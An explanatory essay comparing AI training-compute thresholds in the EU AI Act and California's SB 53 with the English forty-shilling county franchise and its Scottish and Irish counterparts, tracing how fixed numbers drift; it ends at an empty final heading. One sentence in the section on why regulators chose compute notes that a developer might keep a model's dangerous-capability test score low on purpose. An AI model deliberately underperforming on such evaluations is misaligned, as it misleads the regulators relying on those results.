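# Fixed numerical thresholds that drift: the forty-shilling franchise and AI compute thresholds

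## What is a fixed threshold, and what does a training-compute threshold count?

A fixed threshold is a number that lawmakers write into a rule to decide who or what the rule covers, and that stays the same unless they amend it. An English statute of 1430, for example, limited the vote in county elections to people who held freehold land worth at least forty shillings a year. Governments have recently begun to write fixed thresholds into rules on artificial intelligence, mostly based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The two most important at present are 10^25 operations (a one followed by twenty-five zeros) in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26, ten times as many, in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

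Lawmakers can write a rule that calls for judgement instead of setting a number, and leave officials and courts to apply it case by case. Under the EU's data protection regulation, for example, organisations must assess the impact of their work when they process personal data "on a large scale". Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that member states had to decide what counted as large, and they settled on different thresholds. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, an online platform with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union is "very large" and has to carry out a risk assessment. The platform's lawyers can tell from its user figures whether the rule applies, and can prepare if they expect to reach the threshold. An official can check with one figure rather than an inquiry.

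In exchange, lawmakers accept a looser fit between the rule and its purpose. A threshold of 45 million users, for example, stands in for something harder to measure, and the match is never exact.

Suppose a town council requires a fire inspection for every new building that costs more than £100,000 to build. The council is worried about places where crowds gather, and when it adopts the rule, only halls, theatres and blocks of flats cost that much. Twenty years later, wages and the price of materials have doubled, a typical family house costs £130,000 to build, and the inspectors spend most of their week in houses. The rule now covers buildings the council did not mean it to cover, which is called over-inclusion. Over the same years, a firm has begun to sell halls made of prefabricated panels. One of them seats 300 people but costs £80,000, so no inspector visits it. Missing a case like this,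 which the council meant the rule to cover, is called under-inclusion.

The council has not changed the number, but the rule's coverage has changed because the world has. This is called drift. It differs from a bad fit on the first day, which the rule would have had if somebody had built a timber dance hall for £60,000 in the first year. Drift can be awkward to repair, because when one change widens a rule's coverage and another narrows it, no single new number undoes both. Raising the figure to £200,000 would exempt the houses but miss more of the cheaper halls. Lowering it to £70,000 would cover the prefabricated hall, along with every house and perhaps some garages.

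### What goes into the count

For these purposes, an AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run the model on a lot of data and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. For a language model, the data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computers do all of this through arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

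FLOP here means a number of operations, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, and Heim and Koessler calculate that it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

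A developer can estimate the total without watching any chips. For most language models the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula. It holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. The Commission's worked examples are small. One, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the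 European threshold.

Take an invented model nearer the line, with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just over 10^25. If the developer triples both the parameters and the tokens, the total rises ninefold, to 1.08 × 10^26, and the model exceeds California's threshold as well.

The developer can also use the European Commission's other method, which calculates the same total from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip, and the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Nvidia's later H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand of them, running at half that peak, perform about 4.9 × 10^18 operations a second and would finish the 1.2 × 10^25 run in 28 days.

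Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith could have a model above or below the threshold. Heim and Koessler do not consider the exact method critical, because compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that pace, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth.

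The choice of which activities to count matters more. Developers first train a model on a large, general body of data (pre-training). They then improve it through methods such as fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that research on the effects of compute relies on pre-training figures and that fine-tuning, in the data they had in 2024, usually added only about 1%. The EU and California both count more. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, the Californian total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The European Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer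 generates 100 samples of private artificial data and keeps the best ten for training, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

The European total excludes, among other things, safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to teach another model (distillation). Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the parent's training should count too, because otherwise a developer could make a model appear to have used far less compute than the whole project did. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting it, but the final version lets developers leave it out. The same project can therefore be above 10^25 under one accounting rule and below it under another.

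Three more terms help describe what can change while a compute threshold stays fixed. Hardware price-performance is how many operations a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP using methods three times as efficient as the base year's counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues compare effective compute to an inflation-adjusted price and say that researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it.

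### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators could have chosen another measure, such as a model's number of users or its score on a test of dangerous skills. Compute is practical because it is a single measurable quantity and the developer has the records. Cloud companies already bill for chips by the chip-hour, so an outsider can check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data.

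A developer also knows the figure early, because using thousands of chips for weeks requires a plan and a budget. According to the AI Act's recitals, developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore tell, before training ends, whether a model will cross the threshold. A test score is available only once there is a model to test. A developer might also keep the score low on purpose, whereas keeping compute low with the same training method produces a weaker model.

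Besides being convenient, the measure has to track what regulators care about, which is risk. Compute is linked to risk in three steps. More compute predictably lowers a model's loss, which is the amount of error in its predictions (researchers call these regularities scaling laws). Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, meaning success at real tasks. Greater capability tends to bring greater risk, partly because a model that is good at finding security flaws can help an attacker, and partly because people rely more heavily on a model that works well. Heim and Koessler describe these steps and conclude that, since none of them is perfectly reliable, compute is a "very crude proxy for risk".

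Pistillo and colleagues describe some weaknesses of training-compute thresholds. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so a steady rise in compute gave little warning of the new skill. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Specialised models can also be dangerous with little compute. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss many such tools from the first day, even without any drift.

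In a 2024 paper, Hooker questioned whether compute is a sound proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler concede much of this but reply that the objection doesn't account for the modest role they intend for the threshold.

### A first filter

A training-compute threshold is meant to pick out a small number of models for a closer look and let the great majority pass. The closer look consists of tests and risk assessments, and in Heim and Koessler's scheme the results should determine which safeguards a developer ultimately has to adopt. A crude measure should trigger only light duties, or precautions that the developer can later drop, while heavier duties need a better measure. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat the threshold as a trigger for scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long handled contaminated sites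 this way. Its assessors first check whether the concentration of a substance exceeds a set level, and carry out the full assessment only if it does.

The AI Act broadly follows the pattern. Its legal category is a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", and one way a model can qualify is by having "high impact capabilities". Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Its developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But the developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

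SB 53 uses the number in its definition of a "frontier model". Large developers of such models have to publish a framework for managing risk, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports, according to *California SB 53* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI legislation. The idea, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, is that companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, government bodies check, and lawmakers learn enough to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The figure of 10^26 predates SB 53. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023, which set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. President Trump has since revoked the order.

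In a first filter like this, missing a dangerous model is a more worrying error than catching a harmless one. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer spends money on tests and paperwork, but the tests can correct the mistake. If it misses a dangerous model, nobody is required to examine it more closely, and the mistake may stay hidden until something goes wrong. The Commission can designate models below the line, but this is only a partial remedy because officials have to notice them first. Catching too many harmless models is also a problem, since it leaves the regulator less time for the dangerous ones.

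Both errors can grow with time. A run of 10^25 FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic in any year, but its price, the capability of the resulting model, and how the run compares with the largest of the day all change. One threshold cannot hold all of these constant, so lawmakers have to decide which one must stay constant for the threshold to keep its meaning before anyone can say whether it should move up or down.

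## How did forty shillings stop being a high bar for voting in England?

The English statute of 1430 set the voting threshold as a fixed sum of money. It applied only to the counties, each of which elected two members of the House of Commons, called knights of the shire. Towns known as boroughs elected their own members under separate rules. The Parliament that passed the statute opened in September 1429 and Henry VI assented in February 1430, so historians date it to either year. Lawyers cite it as 8 Hen. 6 c. 7.

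### The statute and the people it shut out

The text, as translated in *Statutes (1399-1483)*, begins with a complaint that county elections had lately drawn "too great and excessive a number of people", most of them with little or no property, and that each claimed an equal voice with the worthiest knights and squires. According to the complaint, killings, riots and feuds were likely to follow unless the king found a remedy.

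It is hard to tell how fair the complaint was. *Parliamentary Elections in the reign of Henry VI Revisited* (Kleineke, 2021) describes a system in which the leading people of a county usually agreed on two candidates beforehand, and real contests were probably the exception. But that summer in Huntingdonshire, the sheriff, the royal officer who ran the election, threw out the first result after protests and held another election four weeks later. The sheriff of Cumberland also set his first election aside and replaced one of the two members.

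Under the new rule, a voter had to live in the county and hold a freehold worth at least forty shillings a year after charges. A freehold was property that someone held for life or could leave to heirs. Charges were payments owed out of the land, such as an annuity to a relative. If a man's land would let for 50 shillings a year and he owed his brother 12 shillings out of it, he was two shillings short. The 1430 wording left unclear whether the land had to be in the county where the owner voted. Parliament settled this in 1432 with a short amending act, quoted in Surrey History Centre's *Electoral Registers Research Guide*, which required the land to be "within the same county".

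The sheriff could make each would-be voter swear on the Gospels and say how much he had to spend in a year. A sheriff who made a false return faced a penalty of £100, fifty times the qualifying income. But there was no register of voters and no official list of land values. What counted was the value of the land when its owner came to vote, so if land doubled in value, a man who had fallen short could qualify with the same fields. (Scottish counties relied on an old valuation instead, with very different results.)

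Historians are less sure who lost the vote, because nobody knows exactly who had it before. A statute of 1406 had required everyone present at the county court to attend to the election. Surrey History Centre's guide suggests that the right originally belonged to freeholders in general. The Yale historian Charles Seymour, in a 1915 study of electoral reform, thought it more likely that all free householders in the county voted. Either way, the smaller freeholders lost the vote. If Seymour was right, so did farmers who held their land on a lease or by copyhold (a tenancy under the customs of a manor), even if they were well off. Custom already kept nearly all women from voting, though no statute explicitly excluded women until 1832.

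### What sum would have matched it later?

Clark (2011), in *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010*, estimates that the average English worker in the 1430s earned £4.27 for a year of 300 working days. Forty shillings (£2) was therefore 47% of a year's earnings, or about 141 days' pay. A voter's land had to be worth that much a year, not counting anything he earned by his own labour.

To find the sum that would have matched it at a later date, divide a later value of some price or wage series by its value in the 1430s, and multiply by £2:

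matching sum = £2 × (later value ÷ value in the 1430s)

Clark's cost-of-living index, which equals 100 in 2010, rose from 0.176 in the 1430s to 0.59 in the first decade of the 1600s. Matching the purchasing power of forty shillings (£2) in the 1430s therefore took £2 × (0.59 ÷ 0.176), or £6.70, by that decade. The equivalent sum was £9.10 in the first decade of the 1700s, when the index was 0.80, and £15.80 in the 1830s, when it was 1.39.

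The same calculation with earnings gives a much lower figure for the early 1600s, £2 × (8.87 ÷ 4.27), or £4.20. Clark also lists the prices of individual goods, two of which are relevant here because land produced them.

| Measure held constant | 1600s (first decade) | 1700s (first decade) | 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | £6.70 | £9.10 | £15.80 |
| Average earnings | £4.20 | £6.00 | £15.30 |
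| Price of bread | £8.50 | £9.50 | £17.60 |
| Price of meat | £11.00 | £15.20 | £28.70 |

Around 1600, the equivalent of the 1430 threshold was anywhere from about £4 to £11, depending on the measure. Wages had roughly doubled since the 1430s while the cost of living had more than tripled, so the average worker was much poorer. Parliament would have had to set the threshold at £6.70 to require the same standard of living as in 1430, but at only £4.20 to keep voters as far above the ordinary worker. By the 1830s wages had caught up, and the two methods give figures within fifty pence of each other.

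Neither of them measures exactly what the statute did, the value of land. If land lets for sixpence an acre, a man needs 80 acres to reach forty shillings, but if rents rise to ten shillings an acre, he needs only four. A series of land rents would be the best guide, and *Land rental values and the agrarian economy* (Clark, 2002) builds one from the records of land that English charities owned. The series starts in 1500, seventy years too late for a direct comparison with the statute. It also tracks competitive market rents, which were often higher than what occupiers paid under old customary leases.

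Still, Clark found rapid shifts of income towards landowners and away from wages around 1600 and again around 1800. In those periods, a figure tied to rents would have risen faster than one tied to wages. For example, suppose a farm sold £10 of grain a year and paid £6 in wages, leaving £4 for the landlord. Between the 1430s and the early 1600s, bread prices rose a little over fourfold and wages doubled. If the farm's grain prices rose as much as bread and its wages also doubled, it would sell nearly £43 of grain, pay about £12.50 in wages and leave some £30 in rent, more than seven times as much as before. On such a farm, the equivalent of forty shillings would have been about £15 by 1600. This is only an illustration, since real farms had other costs and their yields changed, but it suggests that the figures based on wages and the cost of living are too low for that date.

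The results also depend on the starting decade and the assumed length of the working year. Bread was about 30% more expensive in the 1430s than in the decades on either side, and starting from the 1440s instead raises the cost-of-living figure for the 1830s from £15.80 to £17.70. Clark assumes 300 working days a year throughout, which he calls "a contentious choice". He notes that Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues assume that farm families worked twice as many days a year in 1850 as in 1450. If this was true of workers in general, annual earnings rose about twice as much as Clark's series shows, and the wage-based figure for the 1830s would be around £30.

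The equivalent of the original forty shillings in 1832 was therefore somewhere between £15 and £30, or perhaps more on a true measure of rents, but a voter still needed only £2. By Clark's cost-of-living figures, forty shillings in the 1830s bought what five shillings had bought in the 1430s. It was 18 days' pay for an average worker, down from 141.

Most of the drift happened under the Tudors and early Stuarts. The cost of living was slightly lower in the 1510s than in the 1430s, so the threshold did not drift for about eighty years. Prices then rose almost fivefold by the 1640s and stayed flat for the next hundred years. They more than doubled between the 1740s and the 1810s, when Britain was at war with France for much of the time, and fell somewhat before 1832.

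### How many people could vote?

Kleineke reports that Simon Payling used tax returns to estimate how many people qualified to vote in the fifteenth century, and arrived at perhaps more than 600 in Nottinghamshire and more than 1,000 in the wealthiest counties. Far fewer appear in election records. After each election, the sheriff sent Westminster a sealed document naming some of those who took part. The longest surviving list from Henry VI's reign, for Yorkshire in 1442, has just over 450 names. The only count that survives from the reign is for Nottinghamshire in 1460, when four candidates shared 410 votes. If each voter cast both his votes, about 205 men took part, which is about a third of Payling's estimate.

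Poll books record how people voted in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but there are still no registers of who was entitled to vote. ECPPEC's *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote*, from a research project on eighteenth-century elections, gives estimates for several counties and warns that many such figures are "calculated guesswork".

| Date | County | Estimated electorate | Source |
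|---|---|---|---|
| 15th century | Nottinghamshire | over 600 | Payling, in Kleineke |
| 15th century | wealthiest counties | over 1,000 | Payling, in Kleineke |
| mid-18th century | Yorkshire | 20,000 | ECPPEC |
| 1826 | Northumberland | 4,000 | ECPPEC |
| 1831 | Bedfordshire | 2,800 | ECPPEC |
| 1831 | Oxfordshire | 3,500 | ECPPEC |

The table cannot be used to calculate a growth rate because no county appears at both ends of it. But Bedfordshire, one of the smallest counties in England, had more than twice as many voters by 1831 as Payling's minimum for the richest counties of the fifteenth century. The table also has no figures between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, when most of the inflation occurred.

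National estimates of the electorate start in the late seventeenth century and include the boroughs, where the forty-shilling test mostly did not apply. The historian Frank O'Gorman, whose estimates ECPPEC uses, put the electorate of England and Wales at about 200,000 in 1689 and 366,000 just before the Reform Act of 1832. J. H. Plumb had also estimated 200,000 for the reign of William III (1689 to 1702), and 250,000 by 1715. According to a University of Warwick summary of the debate, Geoffrey Holmes showed that Plumb had counted only the people who voted rather than everyone entitled to vote. Holmes estimated the electorate in 1715 at 340,000, about one adult man in four.

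Holmes's correction looks about the right size. Turnout averaged 76% in ECPPEC's sample of contests, and O'Gorman found 81%. Dividing Plumb's 250,000 voters by these rates gives between 309,000 and 329,000 people entitled to vote, not far below Holmes's total. ECPPEC's sample mixes counties with boroughs and covers more than a century, so the match may be partly luck.

If Holmes was right about 1715 and O'Gorman about the eve of reform, the electorate grew by only about 8% in over a century. If O'Gorman was right about both dates, it grew by 83%. Even then, it grew more slowly than the population. ECPPEC gives the population of England as 4.9 million in 1690 and 11.5 million in 1820, so voters fell from roughly 4% of the population to roughly 3%. (The electorate includes Wales and the population does not, but this hardly affects the comparison.) The share fell even though the cost of living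 rose by more than three-quarters over the same period, which lowered the forty-shilling bar in real terms.

The boroughs are part of the explanation. Some had a fixed number of voters, which kept the national total down. Bath, for example, had 30 voters for the whole period. The share of people with a county vote may have held up better. Inflation can also add only so many voters under a property test. It raises the value of existing freeholds, but it doesn't give a vote to somebody who rents a cottage and works for wages. Once nearly every freehold in a county is worth more than forty shillings, another doubling of prices adds hardly any voters. This would fit the pattern after 1689, although the totals alone cannot prove it.

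### How much of it was inflation?

Historians disagree about how much inflation contributed to the growth of the electorate, partly because they are writing about different periods. The University of Warwick summary, which covers the years up to 1715, says the electorate grew because inflation increased the number of forty-shilling freeholders and because voters were created artificially. ECPPEC, which covers the long eighteenth century, mentions population growth and the artificial creation of votes in the counties and the more open boroughs, but not inflation.

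In Clark's figures, the cost of living rose by about 10% and average earnings by about 2% between the 1680s and the 1710s. That is too little to have expanded the electorate much between 1689 and 1715. If inflation was a major cause, it must have been the inflation of the previous century and a half, whose effects could take a long time to show. A man whose farm passed the forty-shilling mark in 1580 gained a right he could seldom use, because elections rarely came to a count of individual votes. Surrey History Centre dates the increase in contested elections to the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Many of the "new" voters at these polls may have come from families that had qualified for generations.

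Population growth also added voters, because people divided freeholds among their children and built houses on them, and a house counted as much as a field. Before 1832 Birmingham and Manchester had no MPs of their own, so a man who owned a freehold house in either town could vote for the county's MPs. Both towns were growing fast, and even a modest house could meet the forty-shilling threshold. Fewer of these houses would have qualified if the threshold had risen with prices, so the effects of population growth and inflation can't really be separated.

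The meaning of "freehold" also widened. In 1430 the word suggested a farm, but a person could also have a freehold in a right to money from land, such as a rent charge (a fixed yearly payment that an estate's owner owes to someone else). Seymour found people voting on the basis of annuities, rent charges, their wives' dower (a widow's share of her late husband's land), and even church pews.

An office could also qualify a man to vote. If he held a post for life and its income came from land, he had a freehold in the post. According to Surrey History Centre, the holder needed freehold tenure of the office, land had to belong to the office or pay for it, and the office had to be worth forty shillings a year. After 1664, when the clergy lost the privilege of taxing themselves, most rectors and vicars could vote on this basis, and so could some parish clerks and schoolmasters. Lawyers and candidates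 stretched the rule to cover minor posts. Seymour's examples include a chorister at Ely Cathedral and, at Westminster Abbey, the bell-ringer, the cook, the gardener and the man who pumped the organ.

Some of these people would have fallen far short if the threshold had risen to £15. The wider definition and the falling value of money reinforced each other, most clearly where landowners set out to create votes. A landowner who wanted another vote at the next election could grant a supporter a rent charge of forty shillings a year. This would have cost almost half of a worker's yearly earnings in the 1430s, but only 6% by the 1830s. On paper, an estate worth £1,000 a year could have supported 500 such voters. A sham grant, which the voter privately promised to give back after the election, cost the landowner almost nothing.

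Parliament tried to stop this. From 1712 it tied the vote to a tax assessment on the property, and it passed other acts against fraudulent grants. In 1745 it required owners to have held their freehold for twelve months before voting on it, which made it harder to hand out votes in the week of an election. An act of 1758 confirmed that copyhold land gave no county vote. But an act of 1746 loosened the rules by not counting taxes and local rates as "charges", so an owner whose land let for 42 shillings could vote even if he paid five shillings of that in tax.

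The rule that voters had to live in the county also disappeared. Statutes of 1413 and 1430 required it, but people came to ignore it and Parliament repealed it in 1774. According to *A balancing Act?*, which covers 1780 to 1832, by the time of reform anyone who owned a forty-shilling freehold in an English or Welsh county could vote there, wherever he lived. History of Parliament's *Who could vote?* (2026) explains that the Reform Act did not restore a general residence rule for the counties. The change gave extra votes to people who could already vote. A man with small freeholds in Kent, Surrey and Essex counted in the electorate of all three, so totals that add up the counties overstate the number of individuals. Inflation also contributed by making a second or third qualifying freehold cheaper relative to earnings.

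Nobody has a figure for how much each cause contributed, and one would be hard to produce because the causes overlap. The case for inflation is strongest in the century or so before 1640, when prices rose nearly fivefold while the threshold stayed fixed, but estimates of the number of voters are missing for that period. After 1689 the other causes matter more, though most of them would have had less effect if the threshold had been higher.

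### Was the drift a failure?

The statute was meant to keep people "of little substance" out of county elections, the problem described in its opening complaint, and it failed to do so. By 1832, the forty-shilling bar was as low as a five-shilling bar would have been when the statute was written, and its drafters would surely have thought a bar that low pointless. They also feared riots and feuds, but counts of voters cannot show whether larger electorates brought them.

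Most people today would call the wider vote an improvement, but no one decided who should gain the vote next. A tenant farmer who paid £200 a year to lease his land, and perhaps employed a dozen men, had no county vote until 1832, while the Westminster Abbey bell-ringer had one. The drift helped only those who already owned something that counted as a freehold. On Holmes's figures, three men in four still had no vote after nearly three centuries of drift.

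Parliament may not have noticed the forty-shilling bar falling in the sixteenth century, but that is harder to believe of the eighteenth, when it passed one act after another on who could vote in the counties. Members argued over tax assessments, sham grants and copyholds, and each time they left the forty shillings alone. They had an obvious reason to, since the people who had qualified because the bar had fallen were by then the voters who had elected them. A member who proposed raising the figure to £15 would have been asking his colleagues to disenfranchise many of their own supporters.

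## What happened where the forty-shilling rule was tied to old valuations, raised or kept?

Scotland and Ireland also had forty-shilling tests for county voters. Scottish law measured the forty shillings by a medieval valuation of the land, which inflation did not affect. Irish law, like English law, used current value, and Parliament raised the Irish threshold to £10 in 1829. England kept the forty-shilling test through the Reform Act of 1832 and abolished it only in 1918.

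### Forty shillings on a medieval valuation

An act of the Scottish Parliament in 1587 gave the county vote to residents who held a "fourtie shilling land" directly from the king. The land had to be worth forty shillings by the "old extent", a valuation that officials used for taxes and feudal dues. According to Adam's *View of the Political State of Scotland in the Last Century* (1887), the valuation's origin is obscure, but writers have generally dated it to the reign of Alexander III in the thirteenth century.

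Land qualified on the value a jury had once recorded for it, whatever it was worth now. If two neighbouring farms had old valuations of 50 and 30 shillings, and each let for £200 a year by 1780, only the first could carry a vote. In an 1858 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, the MP James Caird complained that England had a forty-shilling franchise at the present value of money, while Scotland had one at the value of 400 years earlier.

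A Scottish statute of 1474 could have kept the valuation up to date, because it required juries to record the current value of land as well as the old extent whenever an heir inherited. But juries came to copy the last "current" value or multiply the old extent by four, so the new valuation also stopped reflecting what land was worth.

Church land had never had an old extent, and after the Reformation much of it passed to private owners. In 1661 Parliament let these owners vote if their land brought in £1,000 Scots or ten chalders of grain a year (a chalder was a large measure of volume). The grain figure would have kept pace with grain prices automatically, but it lasted only twenty years. Ferguson's 1957 thesis, *Electoral Law and Procedure in Eighteenth and Early Nineteenth Century Scotland*, explains that the £1,000 proved too high. An act of 1681 replaced both figures with £400 Scots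 of "valued rent", for land whose old extent nobody could prove.

Valued rent was another frozen valuation, from the middle of the seventeenth century. Most voters came to qualify by it, because an act of 1743 accepted £400 of valued rent in every case and made the old extent much harder to prove. Anyone claiming under the old extent needed a jury's record from before September 1681. In 1823 the House of Lords was still ruling on what such a record proved, in *Thomas Dunlop Douglas, Esq. v. Sir James Colquhoun*.

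£400 Scots was equal to £33 6s. 8d. sterling. Shortly before the Reform Act, The Spectator estimated that a man needed land worth nearly £800 sterling a year to meet that threshold, about 24 times the nominal amount. The Spectator was attacking the system and may have chosen a high figure. Even so, rising rents had raised the Scottish threshold in current money, while an Englishman still needed £2.

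Judges upheld the idea of a fixed valuation. In the Court of Session's *Captain John Scott and Others, Complainers, v Captain John Sutherland of Forse* (1753), three men claimed votes on parts of an estate in Caithness. Their opponents objected that the valuation included tithes, which the three did not own, and that without the tithes each man's part would fall below £400. The court accepted the claims because the land stood in the tax books at more than £400. One of the judges, Lord Kames, reasoned that Parliament had intended "a permanent qualification". If the original valuation had included a mine or a fishery, he said, the owner kept his vote after the mine was worked out or the fishing failed.

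The result was a tiny electorate. A confidential survey of 1788, which Adam edited, lists 2,662 county voters in the whole of Scotland, an average of about 80 per county. Yorkshire alone had about 20,000 voters in the mid-eighteenth century. Ayrshire had the most voters of any Scottish county, with 205, and Bute had 12. Shetland had none, because the state of its land valuation made it impossible to enrol anybody.

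### Votes on paper

Ferguson thinks Scotland had at most 1,500 county voters before the Union with England in 1707. The number had grown by about three-quarters by 1788, even though neither valuation had changed. In Ross-shire the roll grew from 43 names in 1765 to 83 in 1782. Much of this growth came from "nominal" votes, which landowners created for their friends.

They could do this because the vote belonged to whoever held land directly from the Crown. In Scottish law that position, called the superiority, was separate from the right to use the land and collect its rents. A man could own land worth £10,000 a year and have no vote if he held it from another landowner, and a voter might own no land.

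To create a vote, a landowner first granted the use of some land to a friend. He then surrendered the estate to the Crown and received a new charter for it. Next he gave the intended voter the land for life, except for the rights he had already granted away, so the voter received only the bare superiority. Finally the friend handed back the use of the land, so the landowner recovered his fields and rents after adding a voter to the county.

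Each vote required £400 of valued rent, so an estate valued at £4,000 could support ten votes. This made it easy to count the possible votes. The survey of 1788, compiled to help the Whig opposition, has tables for Dumbarton and Renfrew showing how many votes each landowner had created and how many more he could create.

In Aberdeenshire, 44 of the 178 voters held life interests from the Duke of Gordon, and the survey lists another 33 votes under the Earl of Fife. Together, the two men had 43% of the roll. The survey's compiler wrote "Will scarcely swear" beside the name of one of the duke's voters, an Aberdeen watchmaker. He was referring to the trust oath, in which a voter declared that his estate was really his own and not "nominal or fictitious". Any voter at an election meeting could demand that another take the oath, and swearing it falsely was perjury.

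Many took the oath anyway. In the 1760s the Court of Session began to question suspect voters about who had paid for their titles and whether they had promised to give them back. The House of Lords overruled the court, which left the oath as the only test, and nominal votes multiplied. In 1790 the Lords allowed the questions, and several Aberdeenshire voters lost their places when they refused to answer or answered badly. Landowners then found new forms of conveyance that avoided the ruling.

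A few votes could decide a county election. History of Parliament's *Haddingtonshire (East Lothian)* records an 1820 contest that ended 39 to 38. The Spectator put the price of a bare superiority at £600 to £1,200, and reported that during a contest in 1818 buyers made up single votes by combining pieces valued at as little as £10 Scots. It also reported that four people in Dumbarton, acting together, controlled enough of the 69 votes to decide any election.

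Ferguson blames the Union, not the franchise, for the nominal votes, because the same rules had produced hardly any from 1681 to 1707. He argues that the Union made Scottish seats more sought after by reducing their number, and that it abolished the Parliament that had supervised county elections but did not clearly give the job to a court. The timing only partly supports him, because he dates the rapid growth in nominal votes to the 1760s, after the act of 1743 had given the Court of Session power to review the rolls. The Lords' decision to rely on the oath fits the timing better.

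Poor supervision allowed landowners to create votes, and the frozen valuations help explain why they bothered. English landowners also created votes, but 44 extra votes would have been about 0.2% of the electorate in Yorkshire, while in Aberdeenshire they were a quarter of it. The Scottish rule did stop inflation from reducing the real value of the threshold. But it also kept control of the counties with the few families whose land had qualifying entries in the old valuation books, and those families could distribute the votes as they liked.

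Parliament ended the system in 1832 by giving the vote to owners of property worth £10 a year and to substantial tenants, though men already on the rolls kept their votes. Scotland's electorate, including the towns, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Elginshire and Nairnshire together had 97 voters in 1788 and, by the historian David Fisher's count, 662 after reform joined them in one constituency.

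### Ireland raises the figure

In Ireland a lease for life counted as a freehold, so a landlord could make a tenant a voter by giving him a life lease worth forty shillings a year more to him than his rent. From 1793 landlords could do this with Catholic tenants too. When the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, presented the bill to change the Irish franchise, he began his account of the franchise with the 1793 act. The speech is reprinted in The Peel Web's *The Duke of Wellington's speeches on Catholic Emancipation (19)*.

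Landlords expected these tenants to vote as they were told, and for some years most did. But large numbers of them voted against their landlords in several counties in 1826 and in Clare in 1828. Clare elected Daniel O'Connell, a Catholic, whom the law barred from taking his seat. Wellington's government decided that it had to let Catholics sit in Parliament, and that it would at the same time deal with the voters who had forced this decision.

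Hansard's *Roman Catholic Relief Bill—and Irish Election Qualification Bill* shows that Robert Peel introduced both measures on 10 March 1829. The first opened Parliament to Catholics, and the second raised the Irish county voting qualification from forty shillings to £10. Some MPs who disliked the second bill voted for it to secure the first. Both received royal assent on 13 April.

The usual estimate is that the Irish county electorate fell from 216,000 to 37,000, so about five in six voters lost the vote. The first number is uncertain, because an MP who gave it to the Commons in 1844 added "if I am not mistaken" (Hansard), and old registers can include dead people and duplicate entries. Besides raising the threshold, the act required voters to take an oath, which a speaker quoted in the Lords in 1832 (Hansard). They had to swear that a solvent tenant could afford to pay £10 a year for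 the holding on top of the existing rent. Some people who considered their land worth £10 may have dropped off the register because they could not meet this test or did not want to swear to it. The fall was certainly very large, but the higher threshold cannot explain all of it.

England's freehold qualification was forty shillings before 1829 and for long afterwards, so accounts that say the act brought Ireland up to the English level are wrong about freeholders. The English £10 tests date from 1832 and applied to other kinds of voter, such as householders in the boroughs.

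As a correction for inflation, £10 was not extravagant, since about £16 would have matched the original English figure by the cost of living. The matching figure for Ireland would be somewhat lower, because its rule was about a century younger. But the whole correction came at once, when tens of thousands of people were already using the vote. A milder bill could have applied £10 only to new voters. The Peel Web records that when the Lords examined the bill in committee, Lord Lansdowne approved of the £10 rule for new voters but was uneasy about applying it to existing ones. The government needed it to cover existing voters because they were the ones who had elected O'Connell.

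Three years later, further acts widened the Irish county franchise, and the electorate recovered to about 60,500, still less than a third of its size before 1829.

### England keeps it

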